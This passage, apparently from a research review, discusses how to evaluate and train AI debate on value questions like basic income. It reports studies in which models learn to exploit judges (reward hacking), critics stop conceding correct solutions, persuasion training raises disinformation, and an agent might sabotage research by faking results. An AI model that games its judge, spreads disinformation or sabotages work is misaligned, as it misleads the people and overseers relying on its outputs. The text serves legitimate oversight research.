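Researchers measure persistence by asking judges for a second verdict weeks later. If most of the 30 judges who moved to A still favor A after a month, their votes were probably more than a reaction to a good closing speech. But people can remember a false claim for as long as a true one, so persistence doesn't show that the change was an improvement.

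### Experts and deliberative polls

Researchers can also compare judges with someone more likely to be right. In a design called sandwiching, a person without expertise works with an AI system that knows more, and researchers score the result against an expert's answer. For basic income, economists could provide the expert answer on cost. But they have no special authority on whether people should have enough to live on regardless of work, so agreement with them can't settle that part of the question.

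*DeliberationBench* uses opinions from deliberative polling as its standard. In this method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, researchers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and then give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again. Their final answers estimate what the public would think if it considered the issue properly.

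*DeliberationBench* uses results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the design of chatbots, including a cash grant of $1,000 a month for every adult. The study then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade, and participants treated them as discussion partners for about ten minutes.

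About 44 percent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained more support in the conversations also tended to gain more in the polls. This association was statistically significant for both the political and the chatbot proposals, and there was no sign of it in the control group. The six models had very similar effects even though participants rated GPT-5's answers lower than the others on accuracy and other qualities, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

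A positive association doesn't mean that opinion on each proposal moved in the same direction as in the polls. If support for three proposals changed by +1, 0 and −1 points in the polls and by +3, +2 and +1 points after conversations with a model, the association would be perfect, but the third proposal would have lost support in the polls and gained it after the conversations. Researchers need to check separately whether the conversations raised or lowered support across all the proposals relative to the polls.

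The conversations also differed from the polls in how they affected disagreement:

| Change on a 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Conversations with models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinions, political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation of opinions, chatbot proposals | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in spread was clear among people who discussed the proposals, but the difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). There was no detectable change in the party gap after the conversations. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than other citizens would have, but they didn't test this. *DeliberationBench* tested only conversations with a single model. A debate always includes an opponent, so it might not increase the spread in the same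 way.

### Are deliberative polls a good standard?

The main argument for these polls is that people can accept the procedure without agreeing on which way opinion should move. Supporters and opponents of basic income might both think hearing balanced information and talking to people who disagree is a fair way to change someone's mind. Earlier studies also found that participants learn facts about the issues. Because participants change their minds by considering reasons, the process arguably respects their independence.

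Someone has to choose the briefing materials and the experts, and no choice is completely neutral. The method comes from Western liberal democracies, and all the data in *DeliberationBench* are American. Poll results also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant information had changed too much. A model could do better than a poll by telling people something important that the briefing had omitted, but the benchmark would penalize it for this.

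Two processes can also move opinions the same way for different reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites the political scientist Michael Neblo's argument that the case for deliberation depends on how opinions change, for example through people giving one another reasons. If flattery happened to move support for basic income as much as a deliberative poll did, it would get the same score even though nobody had exchanged reasons.

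The *DeliberationBench* paper warns against training models to score well on its benchmark. A model trained this way could learn which direction the public moved on each proposal and push everyone in that direction, matching the polls without informing anybody.

A single match is also weak evidence. If a deliberative poll had increased support for basic income, A's gain in the example would match it, but a debate that moved judges at random would match it half the time, so the comparison needs many questions.

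*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gives a reason not to simulate deliberative polls with models, although real ones take a lot of time and people. It compares how people, and models simulating people, change their answers after the same balanced briefing. On questions about groups that respondents don't belong to, people became more moderate, while GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction.

### Relying on questions that have a key

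Researchers could also avoid the problem by testing debate on factual questions and assuming that it works equally well on moral ones. Elasky and colleagues claim less for their tests on checkable questions, which they call a "narrower prerequisite." If a procedure misleads judges when the answers are known, there is little reason to trust it when they aren't. But a procedure that passes may have worked only because judges could catch false statements, and a debate about values may not contain any.

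*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used mathematics problems and says its most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to questions without checkable answers. A judge can test a step in a calculation, but on a question of values it may be much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is only persuasive or flattering. Without correct answers, experimenters also can't see when a model starts winning by exploiting the judge.

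Questions with a key are more useful for testing the other measures. Researchers could run several procedures on such questions, rank them by each measure without looking at the key, and then check which rankings match accuracy. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues already allows a small version of this test:

| | Consultancy | Debate | Procedure the measure favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who reversed | 42.5% | 25.0% | Consultancy |
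| Rise in confidence | 16 points | 10 points | Consultancy |
| Change in accuracy | −2.5 points | +16.3 points | Debate |

Reversals and confidence both rank the worse procedure higher. One comparison isn't enough to reject a measure permanently, and a measure that works on factual questions could still fail on questions about values. But researchers shouldn't use a measure to choose a procedure for questions without known answers if it can't identify the better procedure on questions that have them.

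### Which measures to use

No single measure can replace an answer key, but several together would support some limited claims:

| Measure | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Reversals in each direction, compared with a control group | The debate moved judges toward A |
| The same comparison after swapping order and debaters, using several models | A is easier to defend before judges like these |
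| Factual questions that cover both sides' main points | Judges understood both cases better |
| A second verdict after a month | The change outlasted the debate |
| Opinion changes on many questions, compared with deliberative polls | Debates tend to move people as longer, balanced discussion does |
| Accuracy on questions with a key about the same subjects | The procedure works where researchers can check it |

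The Martingale Score is worth adding when judges give probabilities on many questions, because a positive score would suggest that debates entrench opinions. Agreement, confidence and rated quality help describe a debate, but researchers shouldn't treat high values as success.

Suppose A keeps most of its 10-point gain after the swap and the comparison with a control group. Suppose also that judges learn the main facts on both sides and their verdicts hold for a month. The experimenters could then conclude that hearing both cases made people like these judges more favourable to basic income, and that neither a better debater nor ignorance of B's main points explains the change. Someone who believes income should depend on work could accept these findings and still vote against the policy.

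## Training models on debate verdicts

Most debate experiments use verdicts as measurements, but the method that Irving and colleagues proposed also uses them as rewards, so training makes whatever won a debate more likely next time. A judge's mistakes then matter much more, because a model can learn to win through them instead of through better answers, which is called judge exploitation. Suppose a judge errs in one debate out of 100, always because of the same confident turn of phrase. An experimenter measuring accuracy would hardly notice. But a debater in training would sooner or later use the phrase, win with it and use it more, and the mistake would become common.

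An answer key makes the difference visible. If a model answers correctly with probability $a$, and the judge approves correct answers with probability $h$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, the judge's overall approval rate is

$$R = a\,h + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose a model answers correctly 70 percent of the time ($a = 0.7$), and the judge approves 90 percent of its correct answers ($h = 0.9$) and 30 percent of its wrong ones ($f = 0.3$). The judge then approves 72 percent of all answers. If training raises this to 80 percent, the model may have become more accurate, with $a$ rising to 0.83, or better at getting wrong answers approved, with $f$ rising to 0.57. The developer needs an answer key to measure $a$ and $f$ and see which happened.

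*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used simulated voters to train two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write campaign statements for political candidates. GPT-4o mini played 20 voters with different personalities, who compared statements in pairs, and the models were trained to imitate the statement most voters preferred. In a version of the training that also taught the models to predict the voters' comments, Qwen's statements won 53 percent of comparisons with those it wrote before the training, and Llama's won 55 percent.

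GPT-4o then checked the statements for disinformation. The share containing disinformation rose from 5.7 to 7.2 percent for Qwen and from 5.1 to 6.4 percent for Llama, although both models were instructed to stay truthful. With about 1,000 candidates in the test set, either increase alone could be due to chance, but both models moved the same way, and populist rhetoric also increased in both. The voters saw rival statements, but the writers could not reply to each other, so neither could point out the other's false claims as a debater could have.

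### Debate training on mathematics problems

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) described an early attempt at training debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used reading questions with two possible answers and assigned each debater a side. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, examines whether having an opponent keeps a model from exploiting the judge, which the researchers call reward hacking. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on another model's verdicts.

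The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. The model played both debaters. As the solver, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it wrote a short attack on that solution. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

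For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with a judge that read only the solution. They also trained it directly on the answer key to see how much better a perfect reward would be.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered a little under half of what the model lost by training without the key:

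$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

After accuracy peaked, a judge that read only solutions kept approving more of them even as accuracy fell, because the model was learning to convince the judge instead of solving the problems. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A procedure that stays near its best is therefore much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

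Some signs of exploitation are visible without an answer key. In the runs without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. But when the researchers used a weakened judge, its assessments got shorter under every procedure, including the ones in which debate kept it more accurate. Short assessments are therefore a reason to look more closely, but they don't show how much exploitation there is.

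The researchers caution that value judgments may behave differently from mathematics, and that debaters trained with current models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. In their account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they describe early runs without a word limit in which the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

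In some runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, but this did not keep it fair. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers can tolerate this because the judge can still accept a correct proof despite unfair criticism, and because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver.

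It is less clear which answers would survive criticism on a question such as assisted dying, where every answer faces serious objections. A solver trained with the same reward might learn to give whichever answer this particular judge is least likely to be argued out of.

Another result is relevant to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a side experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether the solution was correct or not. The critic was slow to learn how to persuade the judge, although the same model readily learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task.

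For tasks without an answer key, the researchers suggest checking the trained model with a stronger judge not used in training. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge. It would help less on basic income, since a stronger model may have the same political leanings as the weaker one and approve the same slanted answers. Developers could also mix in factual questions about the policy, such as what the payments would cost, and check whether the model's accuracy on them falls while the judge's approval rises.

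### When a critic improves the reward

A critic can improve training only if it makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming and logic problems in May 2026. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, the judge also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree. In the comparison procedure, a form of consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer. The judge's score weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well just by approving everything.

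| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The gain in the first row is also less certain than it looks, because it fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

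In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, because it was summarizing the critic's opinion instead of testing it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics problems, reports that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of ability.

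Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This error does the most damage in training because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while failing to reward a right one only slows learning. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models, however, so they measured the quality of the reward before any debater had learned to exploit it.

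They recommend using debate to label answers only after checking that the judge's reasoning examines the critic's claims and that the critic is a better judge of the question than the judge is. On basic income, researchers can check the first condition by reading the judge's reasoning, but they can't check the second because there is no answer key.

### What the method assumes about human judges

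A frozen model judge is a stand-in for people, and the people have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell listed seven things that experiments with people should establish before anyone relies on debate. Experiments on contested questions have made a start on some of them, almost entirely with factual claims:

| What Irving and Askell wanted to know | Evidence from contested questions |
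|---|---|
| How well do people judge without training? | Debate improved accuracy on COVID-19 claims; nobody can score accuracy on value questions |
| Can researchers identify good judges? | More confident judges of the technology debates were more often right |
| Does skill at judging carry over to other subjects? | Tested only between claims about the same technology, with an inconclusive result |
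| Can training make people better judges? | Neither study compared trained and untrained judges |
| Which kinds of question do people judge well? | Neither study compared facts with values |
| Which restrictions make debates easier to judge? | Both studies used fixed rules and did not vary them |
| Do groups judge better than individuals? | Majority votes helped in the technology study, but discussion did not clearly help |

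Irving and Askell say a debate experiment has to show that honesty wins when the debaters are very good at winning, because honest debaters may beat clumsy liars and still lose to skilled ones. The models in the COVID-19 and technology debates were not trained to win debates, so the results don't show how people would judge debaters that had learned from thousands of earlier verdicts.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show about judges before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by faking results. Debate training is meant to make the agent honest, and part of the argument is that human judges, or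 models imitating them, reward correct answers reliably enough.

This doesn't require judges to be right every time. Suppose judge $i$ gives an answer the score

$$v_i = q + b + e_i$$

where $q$ is the answer's real quality, $b$ is an error that all the judges share, and $e_i$ is an individual error that averages zero. Over many verdicts the individual errors cancel, and the average approaches $q + b$. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that random errors wash out during training but that developers must show the shared error to be small. If judges imitated by a model provide the verdicts, the imitation must not add a large shared error of its own.

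Buhl and colleagues propose measuring $b$ with trial debates on questions that have an answer key, but note several problems. The result may not hold for questions without a key, where researchers can check for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Nobody knows how small the error has to be, either. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure. They suggest, among other things, letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased.

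Experiments have found shared errors of this kind, such as judges keeping mistaken beliefs about a technology after a debate or being swayed by manipulative speeches. More verdicts from similar judges would not remove either error. Recchia and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and found little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight, so there are few estimates of $b$ even for factual questions. Researchers can't estimate $b$ this way for basic income, because they observe only the sum $q + b$.

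Buhl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting their argument to technical questions and excluding value judgments. Irving and Askell accept a similar limit. They suggest that if people turn out to judge some kinds of question badly, developers can train systems to recognize those questions and leave them to further human deliberation.

### Equally able opponents

Models can already out-argue expert humans, which makes training them to win verdicts seem dangerous. One reply is that a debater always faces an equally persuasive opponent. Irving and Askell more modestly hope that misleading the judge will at least remain a losing strategy if the sides are reasonably well matched.

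The evidence for training models on debate verdicts comes from questions with known correct answers. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. In the mathematics experiment, adding a critic kept the judge from losing its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

But debaters of equal ability can still be unevenly matched. The solver and critic in that experiment were the same model, yet the critic dominated until the researchers limited how much it could write, because it could read the solution and tailor its attack. Copies of one model can also be unevenly matched when the model argues one side of a political issue better than the other. The researchers point out that the win rate between two debaters can stay steady while both change their strategies. A balanced win rate is therefore not reassuring, since both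 debaters could be getting better at exploiting the judge.

A perfectly matched opponent cancels the difference in skill but not the judges' shared error $b$. An opponent might reduce this error by pointing it out, if the judges are willing to listen, but the debater it favours has an incentive to encourage it. The closest evidence on questions of value comes from the 2025 debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, where the judge's own opinion may have decided the verdicts regardless of the debaters' skill. The detective-story experiment made only one side manipulative, so it doesn't show whether an equally manipulative opponent would have undone the damage.

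### Limits on length and speed

The other reply is that much of AI's persuasive advantage comes from writing a lot very quickly, which debate rules can forbid. Some direct evidence on policy questions supports this. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its lead over coached elite debaters disappeared. Choosing different judges would probably reduce the advantage less, since the unrestricted AI had it in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants.

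The limits removed the AI's lead over people, but it was still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters in the world. There is no evidence that its listeners judged the issues any better. Speed matters less when the judge reads the debate as a finished transcript, because only the limit on length has any effect there.

No one had trained that AI to win within the limits, either. Training would favour whatever persuades best in the words allowed. In the mathematics experiment, critics with 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although accuracy held up. On a value question, a short limit could also favour whichever side fits into a slogan. "People should work for their money" takes six words, but explaining how a basic income would affect someone caring for a sick parent takes many more.

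Researchers could test matched opponents and equal word limits together by training two copies of a model on debates about basic income that use both safeguards. Judges who initially favoured the policy would supply the verdicts for one copy, and judges who initially opposed it would supply them for the other. If the copies then recommended different answers, training would have passed on the judges' opinions despite the safeguards. If they recommended the same answer, the judges' initial opinions would be unlikely to explain it, but an error common to both groups still could.
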